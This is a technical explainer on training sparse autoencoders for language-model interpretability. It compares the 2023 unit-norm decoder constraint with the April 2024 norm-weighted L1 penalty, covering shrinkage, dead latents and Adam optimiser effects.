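# Decoder norm constraints and norm-weighted sparsity penalties in sparse autoencoders

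## Why an L1 penalty needs a rule about decoder length

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another model, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. For each word a language model processes, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual entries, or neurons, are poor units of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, describes a neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Researchers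 use SAEs to try to recover those directions.

In 2023, researchers usually trained sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the total size of the hidden activations, which was meant to leave only a few of them active. But shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors by the same factor reduces the penalty almost to zero without turning any activations off or changing the output. Training therefore also needs a rule about the length of the decoder vectors. Anthropic used one such rule in 2023 and a different one from April 2024.

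### The network and its loss

An SAE has a single hidden layer, and its hidden units go by the name of latents. For an input activation vector $x$, the encoder computes one number per latent:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i\big)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the latent's encoder weights and bias, $b_d$ is an offset that all latents share, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent is active on an input when $f_i$ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input as a weighted sum:

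$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$. Its direction is a candidate for representing a concept, and $f_i$ is the coefficient of $d_i$ in the sum.

There are normally far more latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues worked on a layer with 512 neurons, trained on 8 billion activation vectors, and tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. With that much room, accurate reconstruction alone means little, since very many combinations of columns can rebuild the same vector. The training loss therefore has a second term:

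$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. The penalty is the sum of the activations, because they are never negative.

Researchers want a small L0, the average number of latents active on one input. L0 is not differentiable (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*), so gradient descent cannot lower it directly, and L1 stands in for it. L1 controls L0 only loosely. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) notes that there is "no direct analytic link" between $\lambda$ and the resulting sparsity. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports runs that used the newer penalty. On a one-layer model, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from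 about 100 to about 20 and raised the normalised reconstruction error from 0.03 to 0.13. But at $\lambda = 5$, L0 was 39, 70 and 33 at three places in two small models, even though Anthropic had rescaled the data so that $\lambda$ would mean the same thing everywhere.

### The scale loophole

The L1 penalty depends only on the activations $f_i$, while the reconstruction depends on the products $f_i d_i$. A latent with activation 4 and a decoder column of length 1 adds a vector of length 4 to the reconstruction and 4 units to the penalty (before the factor $\lambda$). If we divide its encoder weights and bias by ten and multiply its decoder column by ten, the column's length becomes 10. Because ReLU scales with its input, the latent's activation falls to a tenth of its old value on every input, here to 0.4. The latent still adds the same vector to the reconstruction, but its penalty is a tenth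 of what it was. Repeating the rescaling reduces the penalty further, again without changing the reconstruction.

| Activation | Column length | Length of contribution | Plain L1 penalty | Latent active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | yes |
| 0.04 | 100 | 4 | 0.04 | yes |
| 0.004 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.004 | yes |

The same latents fire on the same inputs in every row, so L0 is unchanged. Repeating the step on all latents together brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero for any $\lambda$, since a few more repetitions offset a larger coefficient. The loss therefore has no minimum. It can only approach the reconstruction error that an autoencoder with no sparsity penalty could reach.

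Shrinking a latent's activations and lengthening its decoder column by the same factor leaves the reconstruction error unchanged and lowers the L1 penalty. So wherever a latent is in use, the optimiser has a downhill direction that does nothing for sparsity. Even if training stops before the columns grow very long, a latent with a long column is penalised less than one with a short column for the same contribution to the reconstruction.

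Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) work through the linear case in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* and argue that a deeper, nonlinear decoder generally has the same ambiguity unless its weights are restricted. They list several restrictions: a penalty on the squared size of the decoder weights, an explicit constraint on their norm, or a design that keeps only the $k$ largest activations instead of penalizing activation size. The last works because rescaling the activations does not change how many are nonzero.

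### The sparse-coding precedent

None of this was new in 2023. Sparse coding, a technique from the 1990s, describes each data vector as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. It has no encoder; an optimisation procedure finds the coefficients separately for each input. Jiang and de la Iglesia (2021), in *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization*, give the standard formulation:

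$$\min_{U, z}\ \|x - Uz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 \quad \text{subject to } \|U_i\|_2 \le 1 \text{ for every } i$$

With $U_i$ as the decoder columns and $z$ as the activations, this is the SAE loss plus a bound on length.

The bound took a few years to reach that form. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, fitted 192 dictionary vectors to small patches of nature photographs and got patterns much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. They controlled scale through the coefficients. During training they adjusted the length of each dictionary vector so that every coefficient kept the same fixed variance, which prevented the coefficients from all drifting to zero.

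Hoyer's *Non-negative sparse coding* gives the clearest early account of the problem. Scaling the dictionary up and the coefficients down always lowers the objective, so the dictionary grows without bound and the solution no longer depends on the sparsity term. Hoyer adopts a rule he credits to G. F. Harpur, which fixes the lengths of the dictionary vectors instead of the variance of the coefficients. His objective has non-negative coefficients, a penalty equal to their sum, and unit-length dictionary vectors. It is very nearly the loss that Anthropic used two decades later, except that it has no encoder and also requires the dictionary to be non-negative.

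Hoyer also ran a small experiment that happens to show what is lost when the penalty vanishes. He built 3 by 3 pixel images from ten known patterns: six single bars and four double bars. With the penalty and the length rule in place, his method recovered all ten. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which has the same objective without the sparsity term, failed to find them all at any dictionary size. The six single bars can reconstruct every image perfectly, so learning the double bars doesn't reduce reconstruction error. An SAE that had fully exploited the loophole would also be minimising reconstruction error alone.

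By 2009 it was common practice, according to Mairal and colleagues, to limit every column to length at most one, so that the dictionary could not grow arbitrarily large and the coefficients arbitrarily small. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) observes that requiring a length of exactly one gives the same optimum, because if a column in use were shorter than the limit, lengthening it and shrinking its coefficient to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

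The rule may do more than close the loophole. Jiang and de la Iglesia justify it as a way to stop a few large dictionary vectors from dominating the reconstruction. They tested it on a sparse coding variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over coefficients instead of single values. Without the constraint, 296 of its 450 dictionary vectors looked like noise and barely varied in activation across the test images. With the constraint, only 76 fell below the same activity threshold, most of them coding for single pixels, and reconstruction error fell slightly. The effect is large, but the model was a small one of image patches. Its penalty also differs from plain L1. It compares the coefficients with a distribution of fixed width, so shrinking them towards zero can raise the penalty, whereas under plain L1 it only lowers it. The unused vectors in the unconstrained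 model were also extremely short, not long. The experiment is therefore a reason to expect that a length rule can affect how many latents are useful, but it doesn't show which rule is best for language models.

### The two remedies

Bricken and colleagues took over the classical answer and held every decoder column at length exactly one throughout training, the unit-norm constraint. In April 2024 Anthropic let the lengths vary and instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column, which gives the norm-weighted L1 penalty:

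$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|_2$$

This formula gives a penalty of 4 for every row of the table above, so rescaling does not reduce it. The product $f_i \|d_i\|_2$, the scaled activation, is the size of the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. When all decoder columns have length one, the two penalties are equal.

Both rules close the loophole, so the choice between them has to depend on how far the trained SAE's activations fall short of their proper values, how many of its latents do nothing, and whether the working latents correspond to real concepts.

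### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes a latent's activation too small even when the latent is the right one to use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define shrinkage as this systematic underestimation; another name for it is feature suppression. One latent is enough to show it. Let its column have length one and let the input lie exactly along that column, at size $s$. The loss is $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

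$$f = s - \lambda/2$$

With $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the best activation is 1/2, although an activation of 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly. The shortfall in this simple case is a fixed amount, so it affects weak activations proportionally more. An input of size 4 is reconstructed as 3.5, and any input below 1/2 is reconstructed as 0. Replacing the unit-norm constraint with the norm-weighted penalty gives the same calculation, with the scaled activation in place of $f$. Both schemes penalize the size of the contribution, and this penalty causes the shrinkage.

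### Dead latents

A dead latent is one that does not activate on any input in a large sample. Once ReLU outputs zero for a latent on every input, its weights receive no gradient from the reconstruction error or the penalty, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Dead latents waste capacity, and in a dictionary of millions the waste can be substantial. Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which re-initialises dead latents during training so that they point at badly reconstructed inputs.

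Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how many samples are checked. In 2024 Anthropic called a latent dead if it had not activated for 10 million samples. The 2023 procedure used a window of 12,500 training steps of 8,192 vectors each, or about 100 million vectors. Bricken and colleagues also found many latents that were nearly dead. In one of their runs, a cluster of latents fired around once in ten million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and by their informal account almost none of the latents in such clusters were interpretable. A ten-million-sample test would class one of these latents as dead or alive largely by chance. They also report that the number of dead latents varies with the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training. A fall in that number after a change of recipe is therefore weak evidence about the decoder rule unless those settings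 were held fixed.

### Feature quality

An SAE is meant to find latents that each stand for one concept, and no formula measures that directly. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to judge whether an SAE was working but did not find a satisfactory one. A measure based on total information was inadequate because it could favour runs with hundreds of active latents per input. Instead, they used several checks together: reading the latents by hand, tracking how often each one fired, measuring reconstruction error, and using toy problems with known answers.

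Training loss can be a misleading substitute for comparing a dictionary with the true patterns, as Hoyer's bars show. Suppose two single bars that share no pixels appear together, each at strength 1. Two separate latents with unit-length columns incur a penalty of 2. One latent for the pair, also with a unit-length column, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and a lower L0. The combined latent is correct for Hoyer's images because he included double bars. If he had built the images from single bars that only tended to appear together, the penalties would have been the same, and the dictionary with the lower loss would have contained patterns that were not among the true ones.

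*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) demonstrates a failure of this sort in a toy model whose true features are known. When the trained SAE had fewer active latents per input than the data had active features, it mixed features together and so reconstructed the data better than an SAE built from the correct features at the same L0. A plot of sparsity against reconstruction would therefore favor the wrong SAE. The true features of real language models are unknown, so nobody can say how often this happens in them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note more generally that low reconstruction error does not single out one dictionary, since quite different decompositions can fit the same activations.

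Loss still matters, because an SAE that reconstructs badly has missed part of what the model represents, whatever its latents look like. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for comparing SAEs, treats the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as "necessary but not sufficient", and warns that small gains on it need not produce better representations. Small gains guided the 2024 recipe. Anthropic's team was generally keen on any change that consistently lowered the loss by 1% or more, and acknowledged that it had not grappled with the loss "not being the ultimate objective". L0 was not a steady guide for changes that small either. In some cases, training twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% while L0 fell by 30%.

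## The two training procedures, step by step

### The 2023 procedure

Bricken and colleagues collected their training data by running a one-layer language model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. They kept the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each passage and shuffled them so each batch contained vectors from many passages. They trained the SAE for a million steps on batches of 8,192 vectors, using no vector more than once.

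The loss has the form given in the previous section, except that they averaged the squared error over the $n$ coordinates of the activation vector instead of summing it:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x), \qquad \|d_i\|_2 = 1 \text{ for every } i$$

The encoder subtracts the shared offset $b_d$ from each input vector, a step known as the pre-encoder bias, so the latents only have to describe how the vector differs from a shared centre. The offset starts at the geometric median of the data (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors) and is then trained like any other parameter. The team introduced it because SAEs without it failed on toy problems.

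Encoder weights and decoder columns are separate parameters with random starting values. Many autoencoders use a single set of weights for both, but Bricken and colleagues found that the two learn useful differences during training. When several latents have similar decoder columns, such as three that respond to different kinds of base64 text, their encoder vectors are less similar to each other than the decoder columns are, which makes it easier to distinguish the cases. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, repeated the procedure on another one-layer model and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder vector and its decoder column, where 1 would mean the same direction.

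### Resampling dead latents

The resampling routine has six steps:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the loss on a random set of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length one and make it the latent's new decoder column.
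5. Point the latent's encoder vector the same way, with a fifth of the average length among live latents, and set its bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's stored values for every weight and bias that has changed.

Because the loss is squared, an input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to seed a latent. The short encoder vector makes the new latent fire weakly at first, and only on inputs similar to its seed, so it disturbs the rest of the network less. The decoder column can't be shortened in the same way, because every decoder column must have length one.

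The last resampling happens a tenth of the way through the run, so a latent that dies later stays dead. Bricken and colleagues report that the routine lowered the total loss and produced more latents that were likely to be interpretable. It did better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights. It still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who used a similar routine at Google DeepMind, cut the learning rate to a tenth after each resampling and raised it back over the next 1,000 steps.

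Nanda resampled latents by giving them fresh random weights, which he called the lazy route. About 60% of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, whereas in Bricken and colleagues' main run 4% were dead and another 7% were nearly dead. He thought the simpler resampling might explain the gap but did not test this. His run also had a bug in how it handled decoder lengths.

### Unit-length columns and the Adam optimiser

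An ordinary gradient step changes a column's length as well as its direction. The first implementation by Bricken and colleagues reset every column to length one after each step. This discards the change in length from every update, and under an L1 penalty that change is systematic.

The one-latent example of shrinkage makes this visible. There the best activation $f$ falls short of the input's size $s$ by $\lambda/2$, and a longer column would make up the difference. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the column is

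$$-2f(s - f)\,d = -\lambda f\, d$$

This points exactly along the column. Gradient descent therefore lengthens the column at every step, even when its direction is already right, and the reset then undoes the change.

With plain gradient descent the cancelled part does almost no harm. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, work out what a step followed by a reset does to a column with gradient $g$ and learning rate $\eta$:

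$$d_{\text{new}} = d - \eta\,\big(g - (g \cdot d)\,d\big) + \text{terms of order } \eta^2$$

The bracketed term is the gradient with its component along the decoder vector removed. So when the learning rate is small, resetting the vector's length has nearly the same effect as removing that component from the gradient.

This equivalence fails for Adam, the optimiser that nearly everyone uses for SAEs. Adam keeps running averages of each coordinate's gradient and squared gradient, and moves the coordinate by the first average divided by the square root of the second. The lengthwise pull enters both averages, so it still affects later steps after the reset has undone its effect on the column.

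A single update in two dimensions shows how badly this can go. Suppose the column is $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one, and the gradient is $g = (-2.2, -4.6)$. The gradient is the sum of a part parallel to the column, $(-3, -4)$, and a part perpendicular to it, $(0.8, -0.6)$. Descent moves against the gradient, so a correct update turns the column by decreasing its first coordinate and increasing its second.

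On the very first step, Adam's averages contain only the current gradient. Adam then divides each coordinate of the gradient by its own size, and every coordinate moves by exactly the learning rate, up or down. With a learning rate of 0.1, far larger than in practice, the results are:

| Gradient passed to Adam | Adam's step | Column before reset | Length before reset | Column after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
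| Whole: (−2.2, −4.6) | (+0.1, +0.1) | (0.7, 0.9) | 1.14 | (0.614, 0.789) |
| Sideways part only: (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.1, +0.1) | (0.5, 0.9) | 1.03 | (0.486, 0.874) |

With the whole gradient, the first coordinate rises from 0.6 to 0.614, so the column turns the wrong way. The large lengthwise part determines the sign of both gradient coordinates, and resetting the norm then removes the lengthening but not the turn. Using only the sideways part of the gradient turns the column the right way.

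The example is extreme because its lengthwise gradient is five times the sideways one and Adam has no earlier gradients to average over. In a long training run, the more likely problem is that the lengthwise gradient inflates Adam's average of squared gradients, which makes the useful changes in direction smaller than they should be.

Bricken and colleagues fixed the problem by subtracting the lengthwise part before Adam receives the gradient:

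$$g \leftarrow g - (g \cdot d)\,d$$

They report "a small but real reduction in total loss", without a figure.

### Why the columns still need rescaling

Removing the lengthwise gradient does not keep the columns at length one. In the second row of the table, the squared length rises from 1 to 1.06 for two reasons.

A straight step at right angles to the radius of a circle always ends slightly outside the circle. This overshoot accounts for 0.02 of the increase and would happen with any optimiser. Costa and Tolooshams note that these small excesses add up over a long run.

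The other 0.04 comes from Adam. The gradient $(0.8, -0.6)$ was at right angles to the column, but Adam divided each coordinate by a different number, which tilted the step so that it lay along $(-1, +1)$, no longer at right angles to the column. Dividing both coordinates by the same number would have caused no tilt. Here the tilt lengthens the column, but for the column $(0.8, 0.6)$ and a step in the same direction, it would shorten it. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) analyses the same effect under a different constraint and bounds its size by how unevenly Adam scales the coordinates.

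How unevenly Adam scales the coordinates depends on the data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which the latent activations are known and the noise in the data is equally strong in every coordinate. In that case, the expected squared gradient at the best decoder is the same for every coordinate of a column, so Adam would scale them all equally and the tilt would vanish. Language model activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so equal scaling isn't guaranteed for an SAE trained on them.

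Adam's running average of past gradients also causes drift, because it contains vectors that were perpendicular to the column at earlier steps rather than to the current column. *Training nGPT* (2026), which applies the same projection to a language model's weights, states that it does not correct this average when the weights move. Rajamanoharan and colleagues turned gradient averaging off because they found that their SAEs trained slightly better without it. Doing so also avoids this source of drift, but the uneven scaling remains.

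Nanda accidentally omitted the final rescaling. His code removed the part of the gradient parallel to each decoder column but didn't reset the column lengths, so they drifted. The autoencoder could then lower the sparsity penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening the columns to compensate. By his account, the lengths came to carry "some real signal".

The full cycle is to compute the gradient, remove its component along each decoder column, take an Adam step and divide each column by its length. Stevens (2025), in *Training SAEs*, gives a few lines of code for each of the two corrections. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, still apply both to several kinds of SAE, but rescale before the Adam step instead of after it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, also rescales the columns after each step. Its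 SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations and have no L1 penalty that longer columns could lower, so rescaling is optional. But it slightly improved their reconstruction error, so a length constraint can evidently affect optimisation even without such a penalty.

### The April 2024 procedure

Researchers at Anthropic suggested loosening the constraint before they dropped it altogether. As Rajamanoharan et al. describe it, this 2024 proposal let decoder columns have norms below one but not above it, which can help separate productive latents from unproductive ones. Rajamanoharan et al. kept the norms at exactly one for simplicity.

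In April 2024 Anthropic dropped the limit and switched to the norm-weighted penalty, with the squared error summed over coordinates instead of averaged. The training loop then needs neither of the two corrections, so Adam receives the complete gradient of the loss and nothing afterwards undoes part of its step. In the one-latent example, at the best activation, the squared error still pulls the column outwards with strength $\lambda f$, but the penalty now depends on the column too and pulls it inwards with the same strength, so the two cancel.

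Anthropic initialized the free-length decoder columns with random directions and a common length between 0.05 and 1. It chose this length "in an unprincipled way" from the sizes of the input and the dictionary, and suggested 0.1 for most cases. The encoder started as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent's encoder vector initially equaled its decoder column. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives the reason that each latent then begins as a roughly matched pair, detecting the same direction that it writes.

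A short calculation shows why the starting length matters. Let all $m$ columns have length $\ell$ and random directions, with the encoder equal to the transpose. Each latent then multiplies the input by $\ell$ twice, once in the encoder and once in the decoder, and about half of the latents are active. On average the untrained SAE returns

$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{m\,\ell^2}{2n}\,x$$

With 131,072 latents, 512 inputs and a length of 0.1, the factor is 1.28, so the first reconstruction is about the right size. With a length of 1, it would be 128. The factor also grows in proportion to the number of latents, which fits Anthropic's remark that the initial reconstruction loss rises with dictionary size. The team thought the initialisation needed improvement, and that a better one might make gradient clipping (scaling down any gradient above a set size) unnecessary.

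Both biases started at zero. The decoder still adds $b_d$, but the encoder no longer subtracts it from the input. Removing this pre-encoder bias doesn't reduce the model's expressive power, because the encoder's own bias can absorb a fixed shift of the input, but it can change how training proceeds.

Anthropic multiplied the dataset by one constant to make the average length of an activation vector $\sqrt{n}$. The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ rose linearly from zero to its final value, by default 5, over the first 5% of training. The learning rate, by default 0.00005, fell linearly to zero over the last 20%. A default run had 200,000 steps on batches of 2,048 or 4,096 vectors.

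There was no resampling. Anthropic judged it unnecessary because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training.

### Converting the result to unit length

Free lengths are awkward after training, because raw activations are not comparable between latents whose columns differ in length. Anthropic therefore converted each finished SAE into an equivalent one with unit-length columns:

$$w_i' = w_i\,\|d_i\|_2, \qquad b_i' = b_i\,\|d_i\|_2, \qquad d_i' = \frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|_2}, \qquad b_d' = b_d$$

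This conversion applies the rescaling behind the loophole once to each latent, using the length of the latent's decoder column as the factor, so it changes neither the reconstructions nor which latents are active. Each new activation equals the old one multiplied by that length, so a plain L1 penalty on the converted SAE equals the norm-weighted penalty on the original.

Gerasimov and colleagues do the same at the end of their runs, when they also fold the data scaling into the weights. A published SAE with unit-length columns may therefore have been trained under either rule. The conversion also erases the column lengths learned in training, so studying them requires the unconverted weights.

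### What changed between the two

| Setting | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | Sum of activations | Sum of activations times column lengths |
| Decoder columns | Length one throughout | Any length; start at 0.05 to 1 |
| Corrections around Adam's step | Lengthwise gradient removed, columns rescaled | None |
| Squared error | Averaged over coordinates | Summed over coordinates |
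| Pre-encoder bias | Yes; starts at the geometric median | No |
| Encoder at the start | Random, separate from decoder | Transpose of the decoder |
| Scaling of the data | None reported | Average vector length set to $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Penalty coefficient | No warm-up reported | Rises from zero over the first 5% of steps |
| Learning rate | Decay tried, no gain found | Falls to zero over the last 20% of steps |
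| Gradient clipping | None reported | Gradient norm limited to 1 |
| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 |
| Training steps | 1,000,000 | 200,000 by default |
| Dead latents | Resampled four times | No resampling |

Anthropic believed that the new penalty and the unconstrained decoder norms were the most important change, but said it had not "ablated every decision", meaning it had not tested each setting by removing only that one. Bricken and colleagues did not rigorously ablate the 2023 recipe either. They explained that their modifications arose at different times and could interact, and offered intuition and anecdotal evidence for each.

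Several of the other changes could plausibly reduce the number of dead latents on their own. According to Stevens, OpenAI's researchers recommended initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder for this purpose. A penalty that starts at zero gives latents time to become useful before there is much pressure to switch them off. Bricken and colleagues had listed too many training steps and too-small batches among the causes of dead latents. The newer recipe trains for less time, since a default run in 2024 used at most 820 million vectors, a tenth of the 2023 figure. Its batches are also smaller, however, which would tend to produce more dead latents. The table therefore doesn't show how much each change contributed to the low share of dead latents in April 2024.

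Learning-rate decay brought no improvement in 2023, but it is part of the 2024 recipe. Either it helps only in combination with other changes, or one of the two tests was misleading. The effect of the norm-weighted penalty may also depend on the rest of the recipe, so adding it to an otherwise unchanged 2023 recipe may not reproduce Anthropic's result.

The values of $\lambda$ in the two recipes are on different scales. Averaging the squared error divides it by $n$, which makes any given coefficient weigh $n$ times as heavily as it would against a sum. Multiplying the data by a constant $c$ multiplies the squared error by $c^2$ but the penalty only by $c$. The 2024 coefficient that strikes the same balance as a 2023 coefficient is therefore

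$$\lambda_{2024} = c\,n\,\lambda_{2023}$$

For a layer with 512 neurons, a coefficient of 0.01 under the 2023 loss corresponds to 5.12 under the summed loss, before any rescaling of the data. If the vectors had an average length of 10, the rescaling constant would be about 2.26 and the equivalent coefficient about 11.6. Other laboratories use different conventions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues divided the squared error by $n$ and, in some experiments, also by the average length of the input vectors, and their published coefficients for Gemma-7B are all below 0.01. Comparing $\lambda$ alone is therefore not enough to tell which of two SAEs is more heavily penalised.

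### Normalising inside the forward pass

The columns can also have unit length without any correction after the step. The program stores a vector $v_i$ of any length for each latent and divides it by its length whenever it computes a reconstruction:

$$d_i = \frac{v_i}{\max(\|v_i\|_2,\ \gamma)}$$

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) trains its SAEs this way, with a plain L1 penalty. The small constant $\gamma$ prevents division by zero. Making $v_i$ longer has no effect on the reconstruction, so training cannot lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening $v_i$ to compensate.

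Differentiating through the division removes the lengthwise gradient automatically. As long as $v_i$ is longer than $\gamma$, its gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\|v_i\|_2}\,\big(g - (g \cdot d_i)\,d_i\big)$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to $d_i$. The bracket is the same projection that Bricken and colleagues carried out by hand, and here too it happens before Adam receives the gradient. Adam can still change the length of $v_i$, but the next forward pass divides the change out.

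The stored length still affects the speed of training. *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (2026) gives the general rule for parameters where only the direction matters: the gradient shrinks in inverse proportion to the length, and a step of the same size turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. Under plain gradient descent, a stored vector of length 2 gets half the gradient and turns about a quarter as far as one of length 1. Adam largely compensates for the smaller gradient, so under Adam the longer vector turns about half as far. Steps at right angles to a vector lengthen it, and momentum adds to the growth, so columns can gradually slow down even when the learning rate stays the same. *AdamP* (2020), a variant of Adam for such parameters, counters this by removing the lengthwise part of the optimiser's step itself. The 2023 procedure avoids the slowdown because it resets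 the stored lengths to one at every step.

Jiang and de la Iglesia connect the constrained decoder with weight normalisation, an older technique that writes a weight vector as a length $\alpha$ times a direction $v/\|v\|_2$ and trains the two separately. A unit-norm decoder is the special case with $\alpha$ fixed at 1. If each latent's $\alpha_i$ is trained instead, the autoencoder can again lower a plain L1 penalty without changing its reconstruction, by shrinking activations and increasing $|\alpha_i|$ to compensate. Multiplying each activation in the penalty by $|\alpha_i|$ prevents this and gives the norm-weighted penalty of April 2024.

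## Theory: the same minima, different paths to them

With the same architecture and the same $\lambda$, an SAE can reach the same lowest loss under the unit-norm constraint as under the norm-weighted penalty. Training can still differ because the optimiser takes different paths to the same solutions. The proof that the minima agree, the gradient comparison and the estimates for Adam are calculated directly from the two losses, not taken from a published paper. The conserved quantity and the rule for turning speeds come from the literature on ReLU networks.

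### Why the minima agree

Take the norm-weighted loss, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2\Big]$$

The rescaling behind the scale loophole multiplies a latent's encoder weights and bias, and so its activation, by some positive number $c$ and divides its decoder column by $c$. It leaves the reconstruction as it was, and here it leaves the penalty unchanged too:

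$$(c f_i)\,\Big\|\frac{d_i}{c}\Big\|_2 = f_i\,\|d_i\|_2$$

The loss is therefore invariant to rescaling for every $\lambda$, even if $c$ differs between latents. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) named the penalty reparameterisation-invariant L1 (RI-L1) after this property.

The best achievable loss is the same in both schemes. Every SAE with unit-length columns is also a valid SAE in the free-length scheme, where its two penalties are equal, so the best free-length loss is at least as low as the best unit-norm loss. Conversely, the unit-norm scheme can reach any loss the free-length scheme can, because Anthropic's conversion to unit columns, which is the rescaling with $c = \|d_i\|_2$, does not change the loss. The conversion would divide by zero for a column of length zero, but that column's latent adds nothing to the reconstruction or the penalty, so a latent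 with a unit column and an encoder of zeros can replace it without changing the loss.

The argument extends to local minima, as long as no column has length zero. A small change to a free-length SAE corresponds to a small change in its unit-length version, with the same effect on the loss. A point is therefore a local minimum in one scheme exactly when its converted version is a local minimum in the other. The free-length scheme just has one extra direction per latent along which the weights can change without changing the loss.

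Zero-length columns can add local minima of their own. Suppose a latent's encoder still fires but its column has shrunk to nothing. Giving the column a small length $\varepsilon$ in the unit direction $u$ changes the loss by about

$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[f_i\,(\lambda - 2\,u \cdot (x - \hat{x}))\big]$$

If this is positive for every $u$, no small change brings the latent back into use. The latent counts towards L0 although it does nothing. These extra minima can trap an individual latent, but they cannot lower the best loss.

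The proof holds only if the encoder and decoder can change independently and no other term in the loss depends on the size of the weights. It fails for SAEs that force the encoder to be the transpose of the decoder throughout training, because lengthening a decoder column also lengthens the corresponding encoder vector. Initializing the encoder as the transpose, as Anthropic did, does not affect the proof.

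So if one scheme reaches a lower loss than the other on the same data with the same architecture and $\lambda$, the cause must be optimisation or some other setting. A difference in feature quality is harder to interpret, because many dictionaries may have nearly the same loss and the two schemes could converge to different ones.

The penalty in JumpReLU SAEs counts active latents, so it too is unaffected by rescaling, provided the activation threshold scales with the encoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained these SAEs with unit-norm decoder columns and later found that dropping the constraint did not change the curves of sparsity against reconstruction, though they had not fully explored the other effects of dropping it.

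Comparisons between the schemes should use quantities that rescaling does not change, such as the set of active latents or the scaled activation $a_i = f_i\|d_i\|_2$, rather than raw activations or decoder column lengths. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) uses the inner product of a latent's encoder vector and decoder column for this reason.

### Equal shrinkage

Both schemes also produce the same shrinkage. In the one-latent example, the autoencoder reconstructs an input of size $s$ along the latent's column with size $s - \lambda/2$ under either penalty.

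With Anthropic's default of $\lambda = 5$, the optimal reconstruction of an input of size 10 is 7.5, which is a quarter too small. The loss is 43.75 (6.25 of squared error plus 37.5 of penalty), whereas perfect reconstruction would give a loss of 50. A latent with a decoder column of length 1 reaches this optimum with an activation of 7.5, and one with a column of length 0.1 reaches the same optimum with an activation of 75.

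An SAE can produce this shortfall exactly through its encoder bias. If the encoder vector equals the unit column $d$ and the bias is $-\lambda/2$, the latent computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - \lambda/2)$, which is the best contribution for every $s$.

When several latents fire together the amount changes. Suppose two active latents have columns with cosine similarity $\rho$, and the input is a positive combination of the two directions. Minimising over both contributions at once gives a shortfall in each of

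$$\frac{\lambda}{2(1 + \rho)}$$

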